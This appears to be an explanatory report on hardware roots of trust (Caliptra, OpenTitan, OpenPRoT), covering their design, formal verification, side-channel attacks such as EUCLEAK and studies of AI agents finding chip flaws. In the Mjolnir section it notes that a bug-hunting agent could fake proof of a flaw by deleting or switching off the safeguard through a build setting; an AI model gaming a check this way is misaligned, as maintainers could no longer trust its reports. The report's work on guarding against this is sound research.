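The rest of the chip reaches Caliptra through a mailbox, a shared buffer of 128 KiB in the 2.1 specification. A caller reads a lock register. If the mailbox is free, the caller gets the lock and writes a command code, the length of its data and the data. It then sets an "execute" register and waits for a status. Other parts of the chip can use the mailbox to deposit measurements, ask for signatures, have Caliptra check someone else's signature, or load new firmware.

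A large processor contains many controllers, and some of them may run compromised code. The on-chip bus attaches an identifier to each request, so the hardware can accept mailbox data only from the caller that holds the mailbox lock. Caliptra's firmware sorts callers into two privilege levels, which CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* calls PL0 and PL1. At most one caller has PL0, the higher level, and the signed firmware package specifies which one, so a controller can't raise its own level.

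Only the PL0 caller can obtain a finished leaf certificate from Caliptra. A PL1 caller gets a signing request, which another authority has to approve. Caliptra has room for 32 active sets of measurements, and by default each level has a quota of 16. Without the quotas, a faulty or hostile controller could fill all the space and stop the main security controller from attesting to anything. For the same reason, a PL1 caller can't assign its own sets to PL0.

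These checks depend on the bus identifiers being correct. If the chip's designers give two controllers the same identifier, Caliptra can't tell them apart.

### From a witness to a gatekeeper

The first versions of Caliptra recorded what the processor started but could not stop it, while later versions can withhold permission to run. The dates below come from CHIPS Alliance's conference slides, *Caliptra* (2025), and the later release announcement for 2.1.

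| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement, attestation and the owner's signature check |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | A service that checks post-quantum LMS signatures for other firmware, and bug fixes |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | A full subsystem with its own control unit, ML-DSA signatures and streaming boot |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | Adams Bridge 2.0, with ML-KEM as well as ML-DSA, and L.O.C.K. storage keys |
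| 2.2 | Presented October 2026 | Streaming boot over USB 2.0 |

Version 2.0 surrounds the core with controllers for the fuses and the chip's life cycle, and with a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU). CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* assigns recovery and platform integration to the MCU. Every chip starts up differently, and chipmakers can put their own code on the MCU without changing the core.

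In streaming boot, the chip receives its firmware from another component on the board, typically the server's management controller, so it doesn't need its own flash memory. Caliptra's firmware arrives first, followed by a signed manifest with the hashes of the other firmware images, and then the MCU's firmware. The MCU can't access the memory that holds its firmware until Caliptra has matched that firmware to the manifest. Caliptra then sets a "go" bit, and the MCU starts. The MCU fetches the remaining images and requests Caliptra's approval for each one.

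For those remaining images, the chip's designers must build the circuits that prevent unapproved code from running. CHIPS Alliance provides the "go" signals and recommends how to use them, but the wiring beyond the subsystem differs in every chip.

Adams Bridge is Caliptra's hardware accelerator for post-quantum cryptography. Caliptra 2.1 uses Adams Bridge 2.0, which includes protections against side-channel attacks. The added ML-KEM scheme is meant to stop attackers who record encrypted traffic now from decrypting it later with a quantum computer. According to CHIPS Alliance's release comparison, the 2.1 Runtime can also use ML-DSA for the leaf keys at the end of the certificate chain.

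Version 2.2 adds a USB 2.0 connection for streaming boot and can later transfer that connection to another controller in the chip. CHIPS Alliance (2026) scheduled two talks for October 2026, one on the design and one on new tests that lowRISC and others had developed for it. The programme did not include a release date.

*Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025), puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. About 62%, roughly a million, are for cryptography and for storing and moving keys. The RISC-V cores, the interfaces to the chip and the recovery circuits make up the rest. Caliptra is still small relative to a large server chip. The 2.0 specification estimates its area at about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern process.

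### L.O.C.K. and the keys to a drive

Many data-centre drives encrypt everything they store, and the drive's controller needs the media encryption key to do this. If the controller's firmware can read the key, an attacker who compromises the firmware can steal the key and later decrypt the drive's contents.

Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management) with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm to keep a drive's encryption key away from firmware. Caliptra holds the key in a hardware vault. Firmware can tell the encryption engine which numbered vault slot to use but can't read the slot's contents. When the drive needs the key, Caliptra's hardware copies it directly to the drive's encryption circuit, at an address that the hardware locks during startup. L.O.C.K. also lets a drive attest that it has securely erased its data, which matters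 to operators who want to resell or discard the drive.

According to CHIPS Alliance, an attacker who takes over Caliptra's Runtime can create a new key and send it to the drive, but this doesn't expose data written earlier under other keys. The exception arises during normal operation, when the Runtime briefly handles a copy of the media key under a single layer of encryption. If malicious firmware obtains that copy, it can have the hardware decrypt the key and release it to the drive's controller without the user's access credentials. The Runtime therefore has to erase the copy immediately after use, so part of the protection still depends on correct firmware.

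The guarantee ends once Caliptra has delivered the key. If the drive maker's own circuit leaks it after that, L.O.C.K. can't help.

### Which products contain Caliptra

MacDonald and colleagues describe Caliptra as in production, but which products contain it is less clear. As of late 2026, the clearest public examples are chips that manage and protect servers. For the big processors, the evidence is mostly commitments.

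| Product | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Axiado's Trusted Control/Compute Unit family | The maker offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option and has demonstrated it with AMD servers | Available, but not necessarily in every unit |
| ASPEED AST2700 server-management chip | ServeTheHome photographed it on a server module and listed Caliptra among its features | Working hardware; volume shipments unconfirmed |
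| Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips | The Caliptra specification | Commitment, with no chip named |
| AMD's server chips | The Caliptra specification | Commitment, with no chip named |

In the first entry, Caliptra is a block inside a separate chip that Axiado sells to protect servers. Axiado showed the chip working with AMD's EPYC Genoa and Turin processors, but that doesn't mean those processors contain Caliptra. ServeTheHome saw an AST2700 module on display earlier than it had expected, but one module doesn't prove that customers have the chip in quantity.

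For the Google, Microsoft and AMD chips, CHIPS Alliance uses the phrase "committed intercept", industry language for a plan to include a component in an upcoming generation. Microsoft's post refers to "broad adoption", and ABI Research reports that cloud providers increasingly embed Caliptra, but neither statement identifies a chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* also lists Marvell, Nuvoton and ScaleFlux as members of the project's community, but a company can contribute code without selling a product that uses it.

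A buyer who can read a device's certificates can check more directly, because the specification requires the factory certificate to carry the name "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID". The buyer still relies on the vendor that issued that certificate.

### OpenPRoT, for the server as a whole

A server contains many chips, and each may have its own Caliptra block. A platform root of trust, usually a dedicated chip on the motherboard, checks and updates firmware across the whole machine. OpenPRoT is an open firmware stack for such chips. Its developers say that today's platform roots of trust often use custom interfaces built for one machine, which makes changing supplier slow and costly. OpenPRoT replaces those interfaces with standard ones, so that the same firmware can work on different suppliers' hardware. According to *Introduction*, a guide to the project, CHIPS Alliance hosts OpenPRoT and its developers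 announced it in October 2025. A Caliptra block attests to what happened inside one chip, and the platform root of trust can collect these reports and act on them. OpenPRoT opens only the firmware, so the chip that runs it may still be closed.

### What the surrounding chip can undo

Caliptra's design is open, but the cores that run customers' programs, the memory controllers and the management circuits in the same processor usually remain secret. A backdoor in any of them could expose a customer's data even if Caliptra works exactly as published.

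The surrounding chip can also make Caliptra's reports false. For example, a processor's closed boot code could hash the approved firmware, send the hash to Caliptra and then run something else. Caliptra would sign the hash, every certificate would verify, and the measurements would match the vendor's list, so the customer would wrongly conclude that the approved firmware was running. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip in its table of threats but leaves the countermeasures column blank. The 2.0 subsystem reduces this risk for firmware that Caliptra hashes itself, provided that the chip waits for Caliptra's approval before running it.

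Even an honest chipmaker can integrate Caliptra incorrectly. The specification requires that no updatable code can read the fuses that hold Caliptra's secrets. If a designer leaves them readable by such code, it becomes easier for an attacker to copy the chip's identity. Caliptra also relies on the chip to signal when engineers have unlocked it for debugging, so that Caliptra can clear its keys. If the designer wires that signal incorrectly, someone could inspect the processor's memory through the debug port while Caliptra still attests that the port is locked.

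Caliptra can store only eight measurements before its Runtime starts. A chip that produces more than eight by then has to turn attestation off until the next cold restart, because otherwise the report would omit code that ran.

Chipmakers that use the Caliptra trademark for the full subsystem must keep its main blocks unchanged, but they add their own clocks, firewalls and address translation, and decide how Caliptra's debug levels apply to the rest of the chip. Independent reviewers have audited Caliptra's RTL and firmware under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme. A review of the shared code can't find a wiring mistake in one company's processor, so a buyer also needs evidence about the finished integration.

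## Does publishing a chip design make it more secure?

Anyone can read the RTL of OpenTitan and Caliptra, but a flaw stays in a published design until somebody finds it and the maintainers fix it, which in hardware needs to happen before tape-out. Design teams have several ways to check RTL before then, and outsiders can repeat most of them on a published design, but all of them can miss flaws.

### Full coverage with a hole in it

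Most checking uses simulation, in which a program works out what the RTL would do at each tick of the clock. Engineers write tests that supply inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. To judge whether they have tested enough, they measure code coverage and functional coverage. Code coverage is the share of the RTL's lines and branches that the tests exercise. Functional coverage is the share of situations on a hand-written list, such as a reset in the middle of an encryption, that the tests have reached.

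Google reports that both kinds of coverage are above 90% for OpenTitan's individual blocks and for Earl Grey as a whole. It also reports that more than 40,000 tests run every night, so the team finds out quickly if a change to one block breaks another.

But even 100% code coverage can miss a serious hole. Suppose a chip has a port through which factory staff can read its secret key during testing. Once the chip is in production use, the port should give out only a status code. The designer writes this rule:

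`output = debug_request ? key : status`

The port outputs the key if there is a debug request, and the status otherwise. The designer forgot to check whether the chip is still in the factory.

| Chip's state | Debug request? | Correct output | Actual output | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | No | Status | Status | Yes |
| Factory | Yes | Key | Key | Yes |
| Production | No | Status | Status | Yes |
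| Production | Yes | Status | **Key** | No |

All three tests pass, and together they run the whole line and take both branches, so code coverage is 100%. Yet anyone who sends a debug request to a finished chip gets its key. Functional coverage would reveal the gap only if someone had listed "debug request in production" as a case to test, and a designer who overlooked that case in the code could easily leave it off the list too.

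Engineers can't test every input to a chip. A circuit with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and a simulator that tried a billion of them per second would need about 585 years to finish.

### A proof about Ibex

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to cover all the combinations. An engineer states a property, such as "in production, the port never outputs the key", and a tool called a model checker tries to prove it for every state the circuit can reach. If the property is false, the tool can return a case that breaks it, here the last row of the table. The proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state.

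The most general property to verify in a processor is that it does what its instruction set specifies. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, proved a version of this for Microsoft's variant of Ibex, which adds the CHERIoT memory protection planned as an option for Earl Grey 2. They compared the RTL with a specification in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. An earlier team had translated such a specification by hand, which took effort that limited how much they could check. Ploix and colleagues built a tool to translate it automatically.

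They proved that the processor sends the same sequence of reads and writes to memory as the specification requires, however long it runs, if both start in the same state. They also proved that it never gets stuck. Both results depend on conditions:

- Memory grants each request and returns each response within 10 clock cycles, and reports no bus errors.
- Nobody puts the processor into debug mode.
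- The specification is the team's own modified copy, which the team believes still complies with the RISC-V standard.
- The proof leaves out the results of multiplication and division, and some control registers.
- The optional bit-manipulation instructions are switched off. Another group found a bug in some of them.

The work uncovered about 30 bugs in the CHERIoT variant, almost all in the new memory protection. Four of them let a program gain more access to memory than it was given, which CHERIoT is meant to prevent. In one, the processor checked an address against the top of the permitted region minus the size of the access. If the top was 0 and the size was 4 bytes, the subtraction wrapped around to 4,294,967,292, so almost any address passed. The design was still young then, and the team expects intensive simulation would have caught some of the bugs.

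A bug in ordinary Ibex is stronger evidence of what simulation misses, because that core was already production-ready and extensively tested. Ibex can restrict which regions of memory a program may use. If software changed these restrictions with one particular type of instruction, the processor still checked the next instruction against the old restrictions. Ploix and colleagues don't consider this a significant vulnerability, since software can work around it, but thousands of tests had not exposed it.

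An attempted proof also exposed a bug in PicoRV32, another small open processor. *QiMeng-TheoremV* (2026) reports that AI agents found it while trying to prove that the processor follows the RISC-V specification. When PicoRV32 runs FENCE, an instruction that controls the order of memory accesses, it should ignore one field of the instruction, but it treats the field as a register number and sets that register to zero.

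The same agents made four errors in their first specification of a floating-point operation. They found the errors by running a million tests before attempting the proof, which would otherwise have been based on an incorrect specification.

### Following a secret through the circuit

A processor can follow its instruction set exactly and still leak secrets, because the instruction set doesn't specify how long each operation takes. Another research tool, VeriCHERI, found a timing flaw of this kind in CHERIoT-Ibex. Ploix and colleagues acknowledge that their proof could not have found it.

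Information-flow tracking looks for leaks directly. Engineers mark a secret as "tainted" and add circuitry to the simulated design to pass the mark to everything the secret might influence. If the mark reaches an output that an attacker can see, the tool reports it.

Simple tracking raises many false alarms. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If one input is secret and the other is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, so nothing leaks. A simple rule still taints the output because the secret input is tainted. A precise rule also looks at the values, but it needs far more added circuitry. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that precise tracking made simulation about 144 times slower on the largest processor examined.

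Their own tool adds precision only where a false alarm shows it is needed. Across Ibex and five other open cores, it cut the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times. The tracking still covers only what happens in the simulated runs. It would flag the faulty port only if a test sent a debug request in production.

A proof can remove that dependence on tests. The engineer uses a model checker to try to prove that two copies of the circuit, given the same public inputs but different secrets, always produce the same visible outputs. With the faulty port, a debug request in production makes the two copies output different keys, so the proof fails.

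Such proofs are difficult to find for large designs. *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work of this kind was limited to small systems. Its method uses the symmetry between the two copies to find proofs up to 49 times faster. But one of its ten test designs, a floating-point multiplier, has about 18,000 gates, while the full Caliptra subsystem has 1.64 million. For now, a team would have to apply such proofs to selected blocks.

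### What a leakage contract promises

Cryptographic programmers try to write code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. To do this, they must know which operations take a variable time on the processor. A leakage contract lists everything that may affect timing, typically the memory addresses a program uses, its branch conditions and the inputs to variable-time instructions. The programmer keeps secrets out of those values, and the hardware designer guarantees that nothing else affects the timing.

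Some multipliers, for example, finish early if either number is zero. That is acceptable if it is in the contract. Otherwise, a program that multiplies secret numbers may reveal which of them are zero.

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, proved that a small processor with branch prediction and interrupts satisfies such a contract. They combined that proof with an automatic check of an encryption program into a single proof that the program, running on that processor, doesn't leak its secrets through timing. The combined proof rules out undiscovered timing leaks as well as known ones.

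The processor supports only a small selection of RISC-V instructions and runs one thread. The guarantee also covers only the number of clock cycles an operation takes, so it does not apply to an attacker who measures the chip's power use or fires a laser at it.

### Lasers and probes at Fraunhofer

Engineers can simulate some physical attacks, but finding out how well a chip resists them requires attacking real silicon. Fraunhofer AISEC, in cooperation with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, carried out such attacks on both early engineering samples and production versions of the OpenTitan chip.

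Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* assumes a very strong attacker who has physical possession of the chip. The team etched and milled away the package to expose the silicon, and located the security-critical parts by the faint light that working transistors emit. They then used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to try to disturb the processor's control flow (fault injection), and measured the chip's unintended emissions to try to extract keys (side-channel analysis). The targets included Ibex, the OTBN accelerator, the memory and the encryption circuits.

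The laboratory's certificate at EAL 7, the highest Common Criteria level, applies to its site and procedures, not to the OpenTitan chip.

Fraunhofer has published the evaluation's scope, methods and general conclusion, which is favourable. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* adds that the work led to "several hardening measures" that will benefit future tape-outs. Neither account names those measures or the weaknesses behind them, or gives the number of measurements taken or the success rate of the laser faults. A buyer learns that a capable laboratory attacked the chip, but not how much effort a successful attack would take or whether the chips already in Chromebooks lack some of the hardening.

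Other laboratories could supply the missing numbers, because the suite of side-channel and fault-injection tests is public and anyone can adapt it to other chips. They would still need the equipment and a suitable chip. Nuvoton's parts are not on open sale, and a locked retail chip might not run the special firmware that lowRISC supplied for Fraunhofer's tests.

### How evaluators score a public design

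The main argument for keeping a chip's design secret is that it makes attacks harder. An attacker first has to figure out how the chip works, which takes time, skill and equipment, and some will give up.

Common Criteria, the international certification scheme that many large buyers of security chips rely on, gives credit for keeping a design secret. Huang wrote on bunniestudios that open chips are likely to score worse than closed ones because evaluators may judge a flaw easier to find and exploit if the source is public. He added that most security chips stay closed because vendors can't sell to big customers without certification.

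The scoring rules largely support him. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), evaluators give points for the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge that an attack needs. They score finding the attack and repeating it on another chip separately, then add the two scores. A higher total means the attack is harder, which is better for the vendor.

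Consider an invented attack that takes an expert more than a month to find on a closed chip, but less than a week with the source code. In both cases, a less skilled person can then repeat it in under a day. The points for time and expertise are:

| | Closed design | Published design |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise to find the attack | 5 | 5 |
| Time to find it | 5 | 2 |
| Expertise to repeat it | 2 | 2 |
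| Time to repeat it | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 12 |

A closed design can also earn points for the knowledge an attacker needs, because evaluators classify design information by how well the vendor protects it. A vendor who has published the RTL can't claim that it is hard to get. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses the same method for the European certification scheme.

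Huang's point applies to some attacks more than others. If an attacker needs to know only about the closed parts of an open chip, or needs no design knowledge at all, publication makes little difference to the score. The rules also assume that whoever finds an attack gives others complete instructions, so secrecy counts in the chip's favor mainly when someone first works out the attack.

The score also applies only to attacks the evaluators have identified. The Joint Interpretation Library suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, but attackers can look for weaknesses for as long as the chip stays in use. During that time, secrecy slows honest researchers as well as attackers.

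### Fourteen years and about 80 evaluations

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, September 2024) describes an attack on security chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips. The chips have closed designs and high-level Common Criteria certificates. They are used in YubiKey 5 login keys, among other products. Electronic passports and cryptocurrency wallets use chips from the same family, but Roche had not tested the attack on those.

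The flaw was in Infineon's cryptographic library. To make an elliptic-curve signature, the chip picks a secret random number and calculates its modular inverse. Anyone who learns the secret number for a single signature can work out the private key. The library's calculation time varied slightly with the number, and Roche could measure the variation with an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Infineon had disguised the secret number by multiplying it by a random value, but Roche could recover that value by brute force.

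An attacker needs the device for a few minutes and then about a day of computing to recover the secret key, which is enough to clone the device. Roche believes better software could reduce the computing time to under an hour. The attack also takes expensive equipment and skill, so Roche still advises people to use their YubiKeys rather than no security key at all.

Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for more than 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations of the affected chips. Secrecy slowed him down but did not stop him. He first had to work out Infineon's method from the emissions of a similar chip, on a smart card that let him run his own programs. The project took two years, with long breaks, and at one point he had given it up entirely.

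This doesn't show that publishing the library would have exposed the flaw. A reviewer with the source could have seen that the calculation's running time depended on secret data, but might not have thought it mattered. The developers of LibreSSL, an open-source cryptographic library, used the same basic algorithm to protect against side channels. An earlier paper quoted by Roche described it as safe because nobody had published an attack. Roche now thinks that assumption needs another look.

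### A reader questions Baochip's AES

Huang's mostly open Baochip-1x is a smaller example of what outsiders can do with source code. Soon after he announced the chip, a reader commented on his blog, bunniestudios, that its AES encryption circuit, which Crossbar designed, appeared to use an outdated protection against attacks that measure power use. The reader linked to the file in the published RTL and to two research papers on the weakness.

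The protection, called masking, splits each secret bit into two random-looking shares that the circuit processes separately. A secret 1, for example, becomes either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, at random, so neither share alone reveals the bit. But signals inside a circuit don't all arrive at the same time, so a gate's output may flicker briefly before it settles. This flicker, called a glitch, can depend on both shares at once, and an attacker who measures the chip's power use may then be able to recover the secret. According to the reader, researchers have known about this since 2005.

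The reader recommended a newer approach, domain-oriented masking, which OpenTitan's AES circuit uses. It places registers between steps so that glitches can't spread from one step to the next. *Domain-Oriented Masking* (2016) describes an AES design of this type that needs relatively little chip area and randomness. *Glitch Propagation through Flip-Flops Endangers Masking Schemes* (Reefat, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues, 2026) includes domain-oriented masking in a study of glitches that get past registers.

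Huang replied that he had neither designed nor reviewed the AES circuit, but could believe that the reader was right. His own software doesn't depend on the circuit because it runs AES on the processor. It hides the real operations among dummy ones, and he can change the code if someone breaks it. The reader doubted that this would stop a determined attacker, who might be able to filter out the dummy operations. Both wanted to see tests on real chips.

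Crossbar later commented that it had published a response on its design choices and the security context. The discussion on Huang's blog includes no measurements, so it does not show whether anyone can extract a key from the AES circuit.

Roche spent months working out what Infineon's chip was doing before he could attack it. The Baochip reader could identify the method from the source and compare it with OpenTitan's, but commented after the factory had made the first chips, too late to change their circuit.

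### Somebody has to look

These cases are too few and too different for a fair comparison of open and closed chips, but they show that publishing a design allows review without guaranteeing it. Ibex's memory-protection bug was in public code, and finding it took a university team using Jasper, Cadence's commercial proof tool. The team has published its proof code, but many volunteers could not afford Jasper.

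Attackers can read the same source, so publication helps whichever side studies it first. An open design that no expert has examined could be less secure than a closed one, because attackers can skip the reverse engineering. OpenTitan is in a better position because its team tests the design every night, outside researchers have proved properties of its processor core, and a specialist laboratory has attacked the finished chip. AI agents and hardware-hacking competitions are adding reviewers.

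Buyers choosing between chips should give little weight to the word "open" alone. They can learn more by asking who has reviewed the version in the product, what the reviewers found, and whether the maker fixed the problems before the design went to manufacturing. If the design is open, buyers can also hire someone else to check the answers.

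## How good is AI at finding flaws in root-of-trust designs?

AI agents have found flaws in root-of-trust code that its maintainers didn't know about, but in tests they still miss at least half of the known flaws, and a second scan of the same code usually gives a different list. The best evidence so far comes from Mjolnir, a bug-finding system that MacDonald and colleagues built and tried on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. Four of the five researchers did the work at Google, which helped found Caliptra and OpenTitan.

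### Flaws that don't crash anything

Automated bug-hunting often relies on crashes. If a program writes past the end of a buffer, a checking tool stops it, and the crash shows the bug is real. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, confirmed their findings this way.

Many root-of-trust flaws leave the program running normally. For example, Caliptra's runtime firmware used to accept certain mailbox commands without checking whether the caller had the privilege to issue them. This corrupted no memory, and it was a flaw only because Caliptra's designers had decided to trust some callers less than others. An AI agent that doesn't know this has no reason to flag the code. MacDonald and colleagues collected 34 known security-relevant bugs from Caliptra's core firmware. In 15 of them, the code failed to check permission, identity or a signature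 properly, or left a gap between checking data and using it.

An agent that doesn't know about OpenTitan's deliberate glitch protections may report them as redundant code. It may also fail to flag a security check that needs this protection but lacks it.

The agent usually has no chip to experiment on, so it has to run its inputs through a software model of the hardware or a simulation of the RTL. It also has to work out what a violation would look like, because one won't cause a crash.

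### How Mjolnir works

Mjolnir uses ordinary commercial models with no extra training. Whoever sets it up for a project provides a threat model of at most 90 lines, which lists the trust boundaries, the assets to protect and the main kinds of attack. A scan then goes through these stages:

1. A "project expert" agent surveys the code and documentation and writes a summary for the other agents. The summary includes deliberate patterns that could look like bugs. The other agents can also ask it questions later.
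2. An auditor agent examines each source file and reports possible flaws. It can search the rest of the code to follow up a suspicion.
3. Another agent merges reports with the same root cause, so that ten calls to one faulty function count as one finding.
4. A sceptical reviewer tries to reject each finding. If it can't locate a piece of code, it has to assume that the code is safe. To call a flaw exploitable, it must set out the attack step by step from the source.
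5. For each finding that survives, an agent writes a test that should trigger the flaw and runs it in the project's own test system.
6. An automatic check confirms that the agent ran the test and changed only test code. The reviewer then examines the test and its output, and rejects it if, for example, it replaced the code in question with a stand-in.

Without the last stage, an agent could "prove" a flaw by deleting the safeguard that prevents it. The automatic check has gaps. For example, it treats build files as test code, so an agent could still switch off a safeguard through a build setting. MacDonald and colleagues therefore regard a passing test as evidence for the maintainers to consider, not as proof.

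A failed test doesn't prove that the code is free of the suspected flaw. These tests can't reproduce a voltage glitch, so they can never confirm a finding about missing glitch protection, and Mjolnir keeps such findings open as unverified.

### Twenty-four out of 24

The most detailed trial was on Caliptra's runtime firmware. In three runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a low-priced Google model, Mjolnir left 24 findings open. Caliptra maintainers judged them without knowing which system had produced them, and the final verdict was that all 24 were real. When single agents used the same model with a generic prompt, 67% to 79% of their findings were real. Mjolnir's rate fell from 100% to 76% without the threat model and to 80% without the project expert, so knowledge of the project explains much of its advantage.

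When Mjolnir ran with Gemini 4 Argon instead, it reported nearly three times as many findings per run, and 10 of the 12 that maintainers sampled were real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it reported only three findings across three runs, all of them real.

The 24 findings cover about 16 distinct issues, because the three runs partly overlapped. The 64 findings that maintainers have confirmed across all six targets also include repeats, because 37 of them come from repeated runs on this one piece of firmware and the researchers didn't remove duplicates.

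The maintainers also disagreed about what counts as a bug. When more than one judged a finding, they agreed about half the time, no better than chance. One gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own, while the main reviewer more readily counted missing safeguards that the threat model requires. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputes by going back to the source code and threat model, and 6 of the 24 successes depend on those rulings. Mjolnir still scores 18 out of 18 without the disputed findings, so its reports seem reliable. But the 64 confirmed findings include flaws that an attacker could use only in combination with something else, such as a physical attack.

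### Half of the known bugs

A system that reports only real bugs can still miss most of them. To measure how many Mjolnir misses, MacDonald and colleagues ran it on an older release of Caliptra's core firmware that still contained 34 known bugs. The maintainers fixed all of them after the Gemini models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the fixes.

| Known bugs | Mjolnir, Flash | Best single agent, Flash | Mjolnir, Argon | Best single agent, Argon |
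|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a public vulnerability record | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 22 that maintainers fixed without one | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 hardening fixes, such as erasing secrets after use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 34 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the pipeline. A single agent using Argon found 12 bugs, more than the full Mjolnir pipeline found using Flash. Each figure comes from one run, though, so the smaller differences could be luck.

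Flash's auditors had found 18 of the 34 flaws, but the review stages dismissed 8 of them as false or harmless. One of those 8 was CVE-2026-11835, which lets an attacker swap Caliptra's firmware after the signature check. With Argon, the reviewers dismissed only 2 of 19.

A sceptical reviewer saves maintainers from false alarms, which is a reasonable priority for software that they can patch quickly. That priority is harder to justify just before tape-out, when a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time but a missed flaw may be permanent. A team at that stage might do better to read the findings the reviewer rejected as well.

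It might also run the crudest method alongside Mjolnir. A single agent that examined one file at a time, with the threat model but no tools, reported 33 findings per run for less than $5, and 9 of the 12 that maintainers sampled were real. A Mjolnir run with Flash cost $180 and left 8 findings. The single agent's list probably includes many repeats, because nothing merges them, and this kind of agent found at most 7 of the known bugs with Flash. But the list could still be worth an engineer's time to sort through, since it costs about a fortieth as much. Argon costs more per token than Flash, but a Mjolnir run with Argon cost only $31 because it read less than a fifth as much text.

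Repeating a scan also helps. Five Mjolnir runs with Flash on the runtime firmware produced 25 distinct issues, of which only 3 appeared in every run and 16 appeared in just one. Changing the model made a bigger difference. Three runs each with Argon, Flash and Sonnet produced 44 issues, 36 of which were found by only one model.

### RTL compared with firmware

MacDonald and colleagues scanned the other five targets once each, all with Flash.

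| Target | Type | Lines of code | Findings left open | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's MCU ROM and protocols | Firmware | 12,800 | 10 | 9 |
| Caliptra's DPE, which derives identities for other components | Firmware | 14,300 | 0 | – |
| OpenTitan's ROM_EXT | Firmware | 1,300 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenPRoT's platform services | Firmware | 7,800 | 11 | 10 |
| Earl Grey's top level | RTL | 23,500 | 5 | 5 |

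For the RTL, Mjolnir used the same agents with extra guidance on hardware mistakes, such as values of the wrong width, ways around a register lock, and state machines that can skip a required step. Maintainers confirmed all five findings, and each came with a working test in simulation. Mjolnir's reports of RTL flaws therefore seem at least as trustworthy as its reports of firmware flaws.

It's unclear whether Mjolnir finds as large a share of the flaws in RTL as in firmware. It produced one confirmed finding per 4,700 lines of RTL and one per 1,600 lines of firmware. The RTL may have fewer flaws per line, or the agents may be worse at reading it. A trial with known bugs could distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers ran theirs only on firmware. Mjolnir's RTL tests also simulate individual modules, so it can't confirm a flaw that appears only in the whole chip.

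The researchers are withholding the details until the projects have fixed the flaws. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the chips already in Chromebooks, which nobody could fix, have any of the five RTL flaws.

### Planted flaws in competition chips

Hacking competitions provide RTL with known flaws. Since 2018, the HackTheSilicon contests, which universities run with Intel and Synopsys, have given more than 1,600 participants open chip designs with planted flaws. The most recent contests use OpenTitan.

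*MARVEL* (Collini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 agents on 12 blocks of one such design, which contained 39 planted bugs. The agents found 19. They also raised 14 warnings that were partly right and 18 that they had made up. Each block took about half an hour and cost about $3. The agents found every planted bug in four blocks, but only 1 of 10 in the controller for the one-time-programmable memory, which holds the boot keys.

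The agents depended on conventional tools to find many of the bugs. They could call a simulator, a proof tool and a linter (a program that flags suspicious coding patterns). The linter was decisive for 10 of the 19 bugs and the simulator for 4. The agents that worked without such tools, by comparing code with a catalogue of weaknesses or looking for unusual lines, were involved in the most false reports.

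Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, describe a similar division of labour in their own entries. Simulation exposed debugging functions that stayed on in production chips. An information-flow tool traced parts of an AES key to a register that software could read. A language model flagged a fixed setting that disabled the AES circuit's side-channel protection. Ordinary functional tests could easily miss this flaw because the encryption would still give correct results. Some flaws were found by several methods. Paria and colleagues give no totals, so the methods can't be ranked from their account. They advise treating a language model's findings as suspicions until a simulation, proof or working exploit confirms them.

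Competition scores may also overstate AI's ability to find flaws, because the original OpenTitan code is public and a model can look for places where the competition version differs from it. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the contests' organisers, tested this on 50 planted OpenTitan bugs with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models found 83% of the bugs when they saw only the differences from the original, and 75% to 77% when they saw the altered code and could look up related material. The researchers then rewrote the code so that it looked different but behaved the same. The models still found about half of the bugs, but the share of their reports that were correct fell from nearly 70% to about 15%.

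Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were comparing code, not reasoning about security. The collapse in accuracy shows how much the models depended on the comparison. But the rewriting also deliberately disguised security-relevant clues, and a model that still finds half the bugs is probably doing some analysis. Mjolnir's results are harder to attribute to code comparison, because its agents had no web access or project history, and a previously unknown bug had no corrected version to compare with.

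### Letting AI write the properties and the proofs

Formal verification avoids false reports of this kind, but someone has to state the properties and get the tool to prove them, and AI can help with both tasks.

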